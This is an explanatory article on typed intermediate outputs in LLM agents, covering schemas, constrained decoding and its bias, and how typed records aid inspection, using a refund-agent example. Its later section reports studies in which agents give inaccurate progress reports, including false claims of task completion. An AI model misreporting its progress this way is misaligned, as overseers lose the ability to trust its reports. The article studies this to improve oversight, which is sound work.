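# Typed Intermediate Outputs in LLM Agents for Inspection and Stage-by-Stage Testing

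## What does it mean for an agent to pass typed objects between its stages?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to choose actions, often over several steps and with tools such as a database search or a payment system. The program carries out the chosen action, adds the result to the model's next input, and lets the model choose again. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming et al., 2026) distinguishes agents from chat interfaces by this closed loop between generation and execution. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) divides an agent into the model, which makes the decisions, and the harness, the surrounding software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools, manages memory and recovers from errors.

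Some agents run as one long loop, while others split the work into stages. A stage is one step of an agent with its own input, its own output and a job that can be stated separately, such as "find the policy that applies to this customer". Passing one stage's output to the next is called a handoff. Stages may use different models or the same model with different instructions, and some may need only ordinary code.

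The simplest output for a stage to pass on is free text, which is prose with no declared fields. To pass a typed object instead, the designer first needs a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the values each may take. A typed object is an output that fits the schema. Most systems write the objects in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values, and the schemas in JSON Schema, the usual language for describing what a piece of JSON must look like.

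A few lines of code can check whether an output fits its schema, but this property, called schema validity, concerns only form. Menzo and colleagues give an example from their field in which a schema can require an argument to be a number, but a further agreement is needed to establish that the number is a mass in a particular unit and frame of reference.

### A refund agent

Suppose a shop builds an agent to handle refund requests. It has four stages. The first reads the customer's message, the second retrieves the relevant policy, the third decides whether to approve the refund, deny it or escalate to a member of staff, and the fourth acts on the decision. Each stage has an output schema, here in shorthand:

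```
Request  { order_id: text,
           reason: damaged | wrong_item | changed_mind | other,
           amount: number,
           days_since_delivery: whole number }

Policy   { clause_id: text,
           window_days: whole number }

Decision { action: approve | deny | escalate,
           amount: number,
           clause_id: text,
           within_window: true | false }

Outcome  { status: refunded | refused | with_staff,
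           reference: text }
```

A customer writes in about a broken blender. If the deciding stage answers in free text, its output might be this:

> The blender on order 5512 arrived with a cracked jug. The customer filed the claim 36 days after delivery and the damaged-goods clause allows 30, but they mention phoning about the crack in the second week, which would put the first report inside the window. A full refund of $64 looks fair, though it may be worth checking the call log before sending it.

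As a typed object, the output might be this:

```
{ "action": "escalate",
  "amount": 64.00,
  "clause_id": "DG-2",
  "within_window": false }
```

The paragraph reads well, but it doesn't make clear whether the agent has approved the refund. One reader will take it as an approval with a caveat, another as a request for a second opinion, and the last stage has to pick one. The object is unambiguous because `action` can hold only one of three words. However, it leaves out the phone call because `Decision` has no field for it, so the member of staff who opens the case sees a late claim and may well refuse it.

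### Final answers, tool calls and intermediate outputs

Typed objects turn up in three places in an agent, and discussions of "structured output" often run them together.

A typed final answer is the object that the whole agent returns to its caller. In the refund agent, this is `Outcome`, which the shop's order system can store. *Structured outputs*, in Anthropic's agent documentation, explains that the agent can use any tools it needs and the developer still gets a final object that matches a schema.

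A typed tool call is a request to run an outside program, with the program's name and arguments in declared fields. For example, the refund agent's last stage calls `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount.

A typed intermediate output is an object that one stage produces for a later stage to use. `Request`, `Policy` and `Decision` are examples. An agent can have a typed final answer and typed tool calls while everything between them stays in prose. Someone auditing such an agent would find a call to `issue_refund` for $64 but would have to search through paragraphs for the clause that justified it.

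Menzo and colleagues make much the same distinction in their table of 31 agents for particle physics. They class seven as "structured handoff" systems, in which the model writes its own code inside each stage but must pass on a fixed JSON object, a project specification or something similar. One of the seven is a hybrid that also relies on a fixed tool. Twelve entries are free-form, so these outnumber the agents with typed handoffs even though particle physicists favor precise formats. Most of the rest constrain either the tool calls or the input to an established program.

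These distinctions are not always clear in practice. A single model call can fill in several fields in order, so that the earlier fields serve as intermediate outputs for the later ones even though there is no second stage. A tool call can also come directly from an intermediate object. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025), which describes a system in use at PayPal, separates tools, which the model chooses to call, from functions, which the pipeline calls itself with explicit arguments. The shop could build its last stage either way. A model could read `Decision` and choose a tool, or ten lines of ordinary code could read `action` and issue the refund. The object determines what happens if code reads it, but may not if a model does.

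### How the practice arose

Typed tool calls became widely available in June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced models trained to produce them. A developer described a function in JSON Schema, and the model output a JSON object with arguments for it. For example, the model could turn a question about the weather in Boston into a call to `get_current_weather` with a location and a unit. The training made the object likely to match the schema but didn't guarantee it.

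Typed handoffs between stages have a partly separate history. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulated a software company, with agents in roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. Earlier systems of this kind had let the agents chat, which Hong and colleagues compared to the game of telephone, where a message degrades as it is passed along. They instead gave each role a schema and a format for what it had to deliver: a requirements document, then a list of files and interface definitions, then code. These were documents and diagrams, much looser than `Decision` above.

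A few months later, in *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) proposed writing each model call as a "signature", a short declaration of input and output fields such as `question -> answer`, and letting software work out the prompt. They called the signatures typed, although each field held a free-form string by default and they were still exploring data types such as whole numbers and true-or-false values.

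In August 2024, OpenAI began to enforce the developer's schema itself (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). It used constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema as the model generates. Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, recalled that OpenAI's earlier JSON options usually worked but carried no guarantee, whereas people running open-weight models could already force a match with tools such as jsonformer. OpenAI offered one form of the feature for tool calls and another for answers. Developers did not need a separate form for intermediate outputs, and OpenAI did not offer one, because the answer from one call can be the input to the next.

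By 2025, practitioners were using the term "schema-guided reasoning" for steering a model's reasoning, as well as its result, with schemas. The designer writes the steps of an argument into the schema as fields, so the model must fill in, say, a checklist before it reaches the verdict field. *Schema-Guided Reasoning on vLLM* (Dubrov, 2025) credits the technique to Rinat Abdullin. Dubrov elsewhere dates Abdullin's write-up to 2024, though later researchers cite it as 2025. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as an increasingly popular way to get controllable behaviour, with rubrics, checklists and verification queries as the typical objects.

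### What is common in 2026

Typed tool calls are now nearly universal, largely because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a program offer its tools to any agent that supports it. Menzo and colleagues found that the major coding agents support MCP, including Claude Code, Codex and Google Antigravity. In the July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a unique name and metadata describing its schema. A proposal that the MCP project has since accepted lets developers use much more of JSON Schema to describe a tool's inputs, and all of JSON Schema's current version to describe its outputs.

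Developers can easily get typed outputs from agents, but typing is optional. An OpenAI developer can supply a schema and, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, need not worry that the model will omit a required field or invent a value outside a list of allowed ones. Anthropic's agents return free text by default. If the developer supplies a schema, the software checks the result against it, asks the model again on a mismatch, and reports an error once it runs out of retries. *Input & Output*, in the documentation for the agent framework Agno, recommends plain strings for prototypes and chat, and structured input and output for pipelines. Microsoft's *Producing Structured Output with Agents* warns that some types of agent do not support typed output natively.

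Builders choose whether to enforce a format between stages. *ARIA* (2026), a multi-agent system that tests infotainment software, is a fairly typical example of a system that does. When an agent's response has the wrong format, the harness prompts that agent again, and it allows up to five such failures in a row before raising an error. Downstream agents therefore never receive a malformed message.

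### Two claims and two worries

Free-text handoffs can lose information, which is much of the reason to want an alternative. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) built a bank's customer-checking process as a pipeline of intake, research and decision, in which each stage received only the previous stage's written summary. They then tracked facts that mattered under the bank's policy and had to cross two handoffs. With Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, the pipeline lost 9 of the 16 facts that the agent had discovered. With gpt-4.1-mini, it lost 1 of 30. The same models lost none when run as a single loop, which has no handoffs.

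These counts are small and come from models that were well behind the best available by the time of the study. The agents also did badly overall, with only 8 of 596 runs across all designs both finishing the task and following the policy. The gap between the two models also suggests that better models write better summaries, which would reduce the problem without schemas. Li and Wang call structured handoffs, with a list of what a summary must contain, a natural remedy, but they did not test one.

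Advocates of typed objects make two further claims. The first is that typed objects make an agent's decisions easier to inspect. Gwen Davis, writing on GitHub's blog, says that typed schemas replace "inspect logs and guess" debugging with a definite report that a given message broke a given schema, and calls them "table stakes" for systems with several agents. She is reporting GitHub's experience and gives no measurements. Somov and colleagues write that practitioners also expect to edit the objects and have the result change to match, as when a doctor corrects one item on a diagnostic checklist and the diagnosis updates. In the shop, an auditor could find every `Decision` in which `action` is "approve" and `within_window` is false, then change a field in one to see whether the outcome follows.

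The second claim is that typed objects let developers evaluate each stage separately. Daunis lists this among the principles of the PayPal system, where developers can test pipelines in isolation by replacing the real model with a mock LLM. The shop could write two hundred pairs of `Request` and `Policy` by hand, each with a known right answer, and run only the deciding stage on them. If that stage scores well but the whole agent still issues bad refunds, the problem is probably elsewhere. Daunis reports a 60% cut in development time, but for the system as a whole, so the figure doesn't show how much separate testing contributed.

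Both claims should be tested by comparing a typed pipeline with an untyped one that has the same stages, because splitting an agent into stages is useful even without types. In *Interpretable Context Methodology* (2026), each stage writes plain, readable files to a folder, and a person can inspect and edit them before the next stage runs. Contracts specify what each stage reads and writes, but the files themselves can be prose. Comparing a typed pipeline with a single unstructured loop would wrongly credit the schema with benefits that come from the stages.

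Typed objects can lose details that free text would keep. A schema has fields only for what its designer foresaw, so this one has no place for the customer's phone call in the second week. The designer can add a field for earlier contact, but the next customer may have been in hospital or received the blender as a gift. A notes field would hold such details, but it would put free text back into the object. Typed outputs may also weaken a model's reasoning, since some models do worse at a task when they must answer in a required format, a loss known as the format tax.

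Typed objects can also hide errors. Suppose the reading stage writes 26 for `days_since_delivery` when the true figure is 36. `Request` is still valid because 26 is a whole number. The deciding stage compares 26 with 30, sets `within_window` to true and approves, and that object is valid too. A prose summary could contain the same mistake, but it might also have kept the customer's own phrase, "about five weeks ago", which the next stage could have checked the number against. The typed object contains only the number. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of agents that design computer chips, states the general point: "A successful check establishes only the property that the checker observes." In chip design, compiling shows that a design is well formed, but engineers need other tools, such as simulators and formal proofs, to check whether the circuit does its job.

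## How is a model made to fit a schema, and what does that guarantee?

Developers get typed objects from models in three ways. They can ask for one and check the reply, block every token that would break the schema, or use a model that only picks among options instead of writing text. These methods differ in how firmly they guarantee the form of the output, but none guarantees that the values in its fields are true.

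### Prompt, parse and retry

The simplest method needs only text from the model. *Structured Output*, part of the documentation for the Java framework Spring AI, describes the steps. The developer declares a type, such as a record with an actor's name and a list of films. The framework turns the type into a JSON Schema and adds it to the prompt, the model replies in JSON, and a converter parses the reply back into the type. If parsing fails, perhaps because the model left out a field or put a sentence before the JSON, the program can ask again.

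This works with any model, but the model may never comply. When OpenAI launched schema enforcement in 2024, it reported that an older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40% on its test of complex schemas. Current models follow schemas much more readily. When schemas are too complex, Anthropic even advises developers to enforce only the critical ones and rely on Claude's "natural adherence" for simpler tools.

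Retries help much more with random failures than with failures caused by the setup. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, piloted six Python setups with 25 runs each. With CrewAI, a library for building agents with roles and tasks, 60% of outputs fitted the schema on the first call. Retries raised the average number of calls from 1 to 2.2 but left the figure at 60%. That average is consistent with every failing run making four calls and failing on all of them.

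### Constrained decoding

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each time, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and then the software picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes between these two steps.

The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings fit. While the model writes, a parser takes the partial output and the grammar and returns the tokens that may come next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one:

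```
q(x_t | x_<t) = p(x_t | x_<t) × allowed(x_t) / Z_t

Z_t = the sum of p(v | x_<t) over all allowed tokens v
```

Here `p` is the model's own probability, `x_<t` is the text so far, and `allowed` is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. `Z_t` is the total probability the model assigned to permitted tokens.

Suppose the refund agent's deciding stage has just written `"action": "`, and each possible next word is one token. The model assigns probability 0.45 to "approve", 0.30 to "escalate", 0.05 to "deny" and 0.20 to words outside the list, such as "refund". The probabilities of the three listed words add up to `Z_t` = 0.80, and dividing each by `Z_t` gives about 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06.

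The decoder needs the model's probabilities at every step. Companies that sell access to a model often don't share these, so they run the method themselves. Anthropic compiles a schema into a grammar the first time a developer uses it, which delays that request, and keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use. It also adds a system prompt that explains the format. Such instructions matter even with a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, left out masking without format instructions because it produced incoherent text.

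### How masking distorts the model's choices

The parser checks only whether a token can lead to some valid output, not how likely the model was to produce one after that token.

A customer wants to return a blender because it is too big for the kitchen. The `reason` field in `Request` allows `damaged`, `wrong_item`, `changed_mind` and `other`. Suppose that, without the schema constraint, the model would begin with the token "wrong" 90% of the time and "changed" 10% of the time. After "wrong", it would nearly always continue with "_size", producing a value the schema doesn't allow, and 1% of the time with "_item". After "changed", it would always continue with "_mind".

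At the first step the mask removes nothing, because both tokens begin an allowed value. The decoder therefore picks "wrong" 90% of the time. At the second step "_item" is the only permitted continuation, so its probability rises from 0.01 to 1. The next stage therefore receives `wrong_item`, which means that the shop sent the wrong product, in 90% of the objects.

Now take the model's own distribution and keep only the valid outputs:

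```
P(A, then valid) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
P(B, then valid) = 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.100

Share of A among valid outputs = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 0.08
```

By this measure, `wrong_item` should appear about 8% of the time and `changed_mind` about 92%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, would produce `wrong_item` every time.

In general, masking divides the original probability of each complete valid output by the product of all the `Z_t` along its path (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026, *Constrained Decoding*). An undistorted restriction would divide every valid output's probability by the same number, here 0.109. Masking instead divides the probability of `wrong_item` by 0.01 and that of `changed_mind` by 1, so the largest relative increase goes to the output the model was least likely to finish once started.

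The distortion occurs even when the model has no strong preference. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three binary digits at random, under a rule that exactly one must be 1. Each of the three valid strings should appear a third of the time, but under masking, 100 appears half the time, and 001 and 010 a quarter each. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same bias occurs in grammar-constrained speculative decoding, which generates text faster by drafting several tokens and then checking them.

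Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't make the right answer less likely if the schema admits that answer and the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. The blender case is consistent with this, since `changed_mind` has a probability of 0.1 with or without the mask. But the mask raises the probability of `wrong_item` from 0.009 to 0.9. Without the mask, the program would usually have received `wrong_size` and detected that it didn't fit the schema. With the mask, it receives a valid object and carries on. So masking can leave accuracy unchanged and still turn errors that software would catch into errors that it won't. Shapiro and colleagues cite measurements by Ray (2026) that fit this account, in which hard schema constraints raised validity but also produced more answers that were valid but wrong.

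### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, set out to remove the distortion. Their target is the distribution in which invalid outputs have probability zero and valid ones keep their original proportions:

```
target(x) = p(x) × valid(x) / P(valid)
```

The decoder reaches it token by token by multiplying each token's probability by its "expected future grammaticality", the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid output. In the blender case, this chance is 0.01 after "wrong" and 1 after "changed", and the multiplication gives back the 8% and 92%.

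In most cases nobody can compute that chance exactly, because it depends on every possible continuation. Rejection sampling avoids the need to compute it. The program lets the model write freely and discards invalid outputs until it gets a valid one. Prompt, parse and retry does the same thing if each retry is a fresh attempt with an unchanged prompt, so the older method is free of this particular bias. Rejection sampling is wasteful, however, since only 10.9% of attempts at the blender's `reason` field would be valid and the program would need about nine on average.

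Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, learns from earlier samples. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, it starts from estimates that are too high and lowers them as it finds prefixes that cannot lead to valid output. If it begins by treating every permitted token as safe, its first draw is the same as ordinary masking. One output that begins with "wrong" is enough to show that 99% of what follows is invalid, and the next draw can correct for it. A full object has far more branches, and ASAp learns about a branch only by sampling it.

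Later researchers have approximated the target with other sampling methods or changed the model instead. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar beforehand. Across three tasks and three model sizes, it scored an average of 9.8 points higher than greedy decoding with a mask, with no extra computation when the model runs. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) lets the model write an unconstrained draft first, so that it already gives more probability to permitted tokens when the mask is applied.

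Most of these repairs need the model's token probabilities or weights, so they mainly suit people who run open-weight models. They may also matter less for accuracy than the attention they get suggests, since Lee and colleagues trace most of the accuracy loss they measured to the format instructions in the prompt.

### Models that can only choose

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that doesn't generate text. A program sends it a "state", which can be any text or data, along with typed questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three kinds of question. A Choice asks for one option from a list, a Score rates the state on a rubric, and a Noul asks whether a statement is true and returns a number between 0 and 1. Choices and Scores also return a probability for each possible answer.

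Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows Jev sorting a support ticket about failed payouts. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the ticket belonged to billing, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.66 that the customer was "Frustrated". It answered in 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to give the same answers in prose, which a program would still have to parse.

Since Jev assigns a probability to each whole option, a shared first token can't mislead it as it did in the blender example. The shop could also have Jev choose among approve, deny and escalate, and have code send a case to staff whenever the chosen option's probability is below 0.9. That threshold makes sense only if answers with a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Almeida says TypeSafe trained the model to meet this condition (*Introducing System One Models and Jev*, 2026).

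The restrictions are severe, though. Jev can pick a policy clause from a list but can't write a note about the customer's phone call. It also answers each question in isolation, so it can choose "approve" while also answering that the claim came too late. TypeSafe AI recommends asking narrow questions and combining the answers in code, which here would mean having code do the date arithmetic.

Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, writes that Jev never makes type errors and "can't hallucinate". The first claim follows from the design, but the second holds only in a narrow sense. Cornelißen (2026), in *Jev*, accepts that the design rules out type errors but not hallucinations. Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, calls the hallucination claim "a semantic dodge", because Jev can still answer that the sky is red if red is on the list of allowed answers.

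Goedecke also notes that an ordinary LLM can do much the same job. The developer writes the start of the reply, up to `"choice": "`, and has the model generate a single token from the permitted options. For options longer than one token, Goedecke suggests numbering them, or generating only the first token if the options begin differently. Numbering looks safer, because generating only the first token would bring back the blender problem. "wrong" would be counted as `wrong_item` even when the model would have gone on to generate `wrong_size`.

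### Where the guarantee stops

The providers' current documentation lists several cases, including refusals, in which an enforced schema doesn't hold. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, Anthropic marks the response with the stop reason `refusal`, and the text may not match the schema. The request still returns the usual success code, so a program that checks only that code will miss the refusal. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. Designers who use schema-guided reasoning will need to word their fields accordingly.

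Length is another limit, because a response stops when it reaches the maximum number of tokens, often with the last brackets missing.

Providers also enforce only part of JSON Schema. The shop might require `days_since_delivery` to be at least zero. OpenAI can enforce a minimum, except on fine-tuned models. Anthropic doesn't support numerical limits and returns an error if a developer sends one directly. Some of its software libraries adapt the schema before sending it and validate the reply afterwards, so the limit is checked only after the model has replied.

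Some of the gaps are easy to overlook. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalization of values from a list, so a schema that allows "Conversation topic 3" can yield "Conversation Topic 3" with no error, and code that checks for an exact match will fail. Its models also write required fields before optional ones, regardless of their order in the schema. If an optional checklist is listed before a required verdict, the model will still write the verdict first, so the checklist can't inform it. Bugs can also prevent enforcement. According to an October 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, requests run in the background ignored a strict schema that worked in the foreground.

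A far more important limit is that output can fit the schema and still be wrong. OpenAI's guide states that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes" and warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, even when the input is unrelated to it. If a customer writes only to thank the shop, a strict `Request` still requires an order number, a reason and an amount, and the model may invent all three. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases, which works only if the schema permits them.

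### How often valid objects are wrong

In their main benchmark, Shapiro and colleagues measured form and correctness separately. They used five business tasks with synthetic data: extracting fields from invoices and complaints, writing SQL database queries, summarizing reports, answering compliance questions from a policy, and routing support requests. Six Python setups each handled 300 distinct inputs three times, for 5,400 runs in all. The setups were PydanticAI, LangGraph, DSPy, CrewAI, Agno and a plain one that used only the provider's software development kit (SDK). All six called gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and asked for structured output. The researchers then checked each object against the schema again, regardless of what the library had reported, and scored its content with fixed rules.

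Overall, 68.4% of outputs were valid, and the mean task score was 0.638 out of 1. PydanticAI and LangGraph produced valid objects every time and DSPy 99.8% of the time. Their mean scores were between 0.91 and 0.94. The plain SDK and Agno each produced valid objects 38.8% of the time and CrewAI 32.8%. Their mean scores were between 0.31 and 0.37.

The low figures are probably weak evidence of how well a model can follow a schema. The plain SDK setup used the provider's schema enforcement, which should give nearly perfect validity, and its validity was 100% in the 25-run pilot. In the main run, its validity was 33.3% on three of the five tasks, as would happen if one of the three repetitions worked and the other two failed as a batch. Its valid objects were as good as any other setup's. Dividing its mean score by its validity rate gives about 0.95, against 0.94 for PydanticAI and LangGraph.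 Shapiro and colleagues attribute the gaps to whole configurations, including the connecting code and package versions, rather than to the libraries' features.

The results within the valid objects are more informative. Shapiro and colleagues flagged every valid output that scored below 0.99:

| Task | Valid outputs | Flagged | Share flagged | Mean score of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance questions | 609 | 370 | 61% | 0.98 |
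| Extraction | 1,194 | 642 | 54% | 0.91 |
| Support routing | 551 | 175 | 32% | 0.93 |
| SQL | 600 | 94 | 16% | 0.84 |
| Summaries | 737 | 9 | 1% | 1.00 |

The last column divides each task's reported mean score by its share of valid outputs, on the assumption that invalid outputs scored zero.

About 35% of all valid objects scored below the threshold and were flagged, but the severity of their errors differed by task. Most flagged compliance answers must have lost only a little of their score, since valid compliance answers averaged 0.98. The flagged SQL queries seem to have failed completely, because a mean of 0.84 is what results if 16% of queries score zero and the rest score one. The SQL task therefore had few flags but more serious errors. No person has reviewed the automatic scoring behind the flags, and the data are cleaner than real invoices. A current model would probably make fewer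 of these mistakes, but its schema check would be no better at finding the rest.

Further checks in the application didn't close the gap either. When Shapiro and colleagues added validators for each domain to PydanticAI, the compliance score rose from 0.966 to 0.973 and the routing score from 0.920 to 0.933, but the SQL score didn't change.

They advise logging three separate events for each call: the provider's output, the result of the local schema check, and the verdict of a task scorer or human reviewer. A library's report of success can't replace these, since it may mean only that the call finished. In the refund agent, the log would hold the model's raw reply, the result of checking it against `Request`, and a later comparison of `days_since_delivery` with the courier's records. It would then show that the earlier error, 26 days instead of 36, passed the schema check but failed the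 comparison.

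## What can an inspector learn from typed records that free text hides?

After a month, the refund agent has made a thousand decisions. If the harness saves every stage's object to a database under a case number, an inspector can check all of them at once. This query returns every refund that the agent approved although the policy field marks the claim as too late:

```
SELECT case_id, amount, clause_id
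FROM decisions
WHERE action = 'approve' AND within_window = false
```

The model wrote `within_window` itself, so the inspector may prefer to redo the comparison from the objects of the earlier stages:

```
SELECT d.case_id
FROM decisions d
JOIN requests r ON r.case_id = d.case_id
JOIN policies p ON p.case_id = d.case_id
WHERE d.action = 'approve'
  AND r.days_since_delivery > p.window_days
```

Suppose the first query returns 14 cases, and the second returns the same 14 and 9 more. In the 14, the model marked a claim as late and approved it anyway. The approval may have gone against the policy, or there may have been a reason for it that `Decision` has no field for. In the other 9, the model got the comparison wrong and wrote `true`, although its inputs showed that the claim was late. The shop can fix that error by having code compare the two numbers, but someone will have to read the 14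 cases to look for the cause.

The inspector can also calculate what share of damage claims the agent approves and whether that share changed when the shop switched models. The shop could even run the second check on each decision before paying the claim, so that the check could prevent wrong payments as well as find them afterward.

### The same check on prose

If the deciding stage had written paragraphs instead of typed records, a person reading one a minute would need about 17 hours to read a thousand of them, and nearly as long again to answer the next question. Keyword search is quick but unreliable. A search for "approve" misses "a full refund of $64 looks fair" and matches "I can't approve this". The realistic option is to have a second LLM read each paragraph and fill in the fields.

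*SEAR* (Zhang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a large-scale system that turns LLM conversations into typed records. It runs inside an LLM gateway, software that passes requests from many applications to models from different providers. The system samples conversations, and an LLM judge reads each one and fills in four linked database tables. Together with a table of operating data, these give about a hundred typed columns that anyone can query. One group of columns records whether a request needed a tool call, whether the model made one, who was responsible for any problem, and how serious the problem was.

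Two senior engineers labeled 300 conversations by hand for comparison. With its default settings (GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort), the judge got 9.2% of the labels wrong overall and 6.2% wrong in true-or-false columns.

That accuracy would be good enough for finding bad refunds but not for counting them. Suppose 20 of the shop's thousand decisions broke the policy, and a judge labeled each paragraph with 93.8% accuracy in both directions. It would catch about 19 of the 20 and also flag about 61 of the 980 sound decisions. An inspector could read those 80 paragraphs in an afternoon, but reporting 80 violations would overstate the true number fourfold. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, so the advantage of typed records over prose is likely to shrink as judges improve. But no judge can recover a decision that the paragraph leaves open, as the blender paragraph did.

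SEAR also shows the limits of rule-based checks. Because its columns overlap, a query can find contradictions, such as a severity rating for a tool call that nobody requested and the model never made. With the judge's weakest settings, these checks flagged 34 of the 300 conversations, and removing those conversations cut the error rate by a relative 7.5%. With the default settings, the checks flagged only 2, and removing those didn't help. About 9% of the labels were still wrong, but nearly all of them were consistent with the labels in overlapping columns, so the rules missed them.

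The schema also caused another of the judge's errors. The judge sometimes mistook its own instruction to write JSON for part of the user's request, and recorded that the request required a particular output format. This happened in 22 of 300 conversations with GPT-5-mini at low effort and in none with GPT-5.2 at high effort. Zhang and colleagues could identify the mistake because the judge writes its reasoning in a temporary text field before it fills in the columns. SEAR deletes that field before saving the record, so someone with only the database would see `true` in the column without the reasoning behind it.

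Typed columns were still useful in practice. For one customer's simple tasks, a query ranked the available models by quality and found one that cost 90% less per input token than the model in use. Zhang and colleagues replayed 100 conversations with the cheaper model and compared the answers by hand. They judged 72 pairs equal, preferred the cheaper model in 12 and preferred the original in 16.

### Fields that code writes and fields that the model writes

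A typed record can mix two kinds of evidence that look identical in a database. Code writes some fields, such as which tool ran, when it ran, its arguments and what it returned. The model writes others about its own work, such as a status, a confidence score or a reason. A reference number that the harness copies from the payment system's response into `Outcome` is good evidence that a refund went through, while a model-written `"status": "refunded"` shows only that the model reported one.

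SEAR keeps values from different sources apart. The gateway logs delay, cost and errors for every request. Code copies another 20 columns, such as message counts, straight from the raw conversation, and the judge fills in the rest.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested how far an agent's own status reports can be trusted. In τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, they instructed the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task. The four tags meant that the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. To find the right tag without looking at the model's answer, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and checked its state. The environment's state doesn't distinguish the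 two stages before the first action, so they accepted either tag there.

Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them nearly always left the tag out, while the other seven included it at least 93% of the time. Among the models that did report, accuracy depended heavily on the stage:

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
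| gpt-5.6-sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| gpt-6-astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The last two rows show results under lenient parsing, because both models put tags inside JSON that the strict parser rejected. Under strict parsing, gpt-6-astra scored zero throughout.

In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage before the first action, even though the agent had already changed something. The rest marked the task as complete too early. Gpt-6-astra often reported a finished task as unfinished. Some of these errors may depend on what "completed" means. When the right outcome was to transfer the customer to a person, a different tag could be reasonable, so the schema's designer would have to define what "completed" covers.

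A schema check would have caught few of these errors, since nine of the eleven models never produced a malformed tag. The task result did not reveal them either. In one gpt-5.5 run, the agent succeeded although both of its mid-task reports were wrong.

Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios that let them choose when a report was due. Models usually failed by omitting the report or making a tool call instead. An enforced schema with a required status field would prevent most of these omissions, but not wrong values. In one experiment, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. This brought the task no closer to completion, but false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The researchers made both changes together, so it's unclear which one mattered. Perhaps some models meant that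 their own part was done, but an inspector who counted `completed` values would still be misled.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to check a progress report against independent state wherever it exists. The refund agent would take `status` from the payment system and `days_since_delivery` from the courier's records. The model would write only what no other system records, such as the customer's reason for the return.

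Confidence scores and reasons are harder to check. The shop can compare the scores with results on past cases, but a fluent reason may have played no part in the choice. The `action` field doesn't have this problem if ordinary code acts on it, because the field is then the decision itself.

### Following a result back through the stages

An inspector needs links between records, as well as fields within them, to find which stage caused a bad refund.

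*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for structural engineering. The agent turns a request into a model of a building frame, with its members, supports and loads, then validates the model, runs a solver and writes a report. Each stage saves a typed object that can include a revision number, the tool that produced it and the earlier objects it depends on. The harness separately logs every tool call with its inputs and its result or error. If the report gives a displacement of 12 millimeters, a reviewer can look for the solver run behind that number and the version of the frame it used. If there is no such run, the number is unsupported, even if the report is convincing.

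Qin and colleagues tested nine models on 50 standard tasks, three times each. In one setup, where the agent had only generic guidance about structures, its structural model passed a basic check for existence and size in 87% of the 1,350 runs. But the structural model matched the reference in only 25% of runs, and 22% passed every check. An inspector who relied on the basic check would have overestimated the agent's success rate about fourfold.

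The stage records show that most of those failed runs did produce a structural model, but the wrong one. Locating the failure also took reference models, which Qin and colleagues had prepared in advance. An engineer on a new project wouldn't have them. Success rose to 82.9% with specialized guidance, but the setups with and without it both used typed objects, so the gain isn't evidence that typing helps.

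Inspectors also need to interpret missing records with care, because an agent that never ran the solver may have stopped for a good reason or crashed. StructureClaw therefore distinguishes four endings: completion, a request for clarification, a refusal to run on bad input, and an unsupported request. Its benchmark gives no credit for inaction alone; the agent must also have asked the right question or given the right explanation. Similarly, in the shop, a case with no call to `issue_refund` might be a refusal, an escalation or a timeout.

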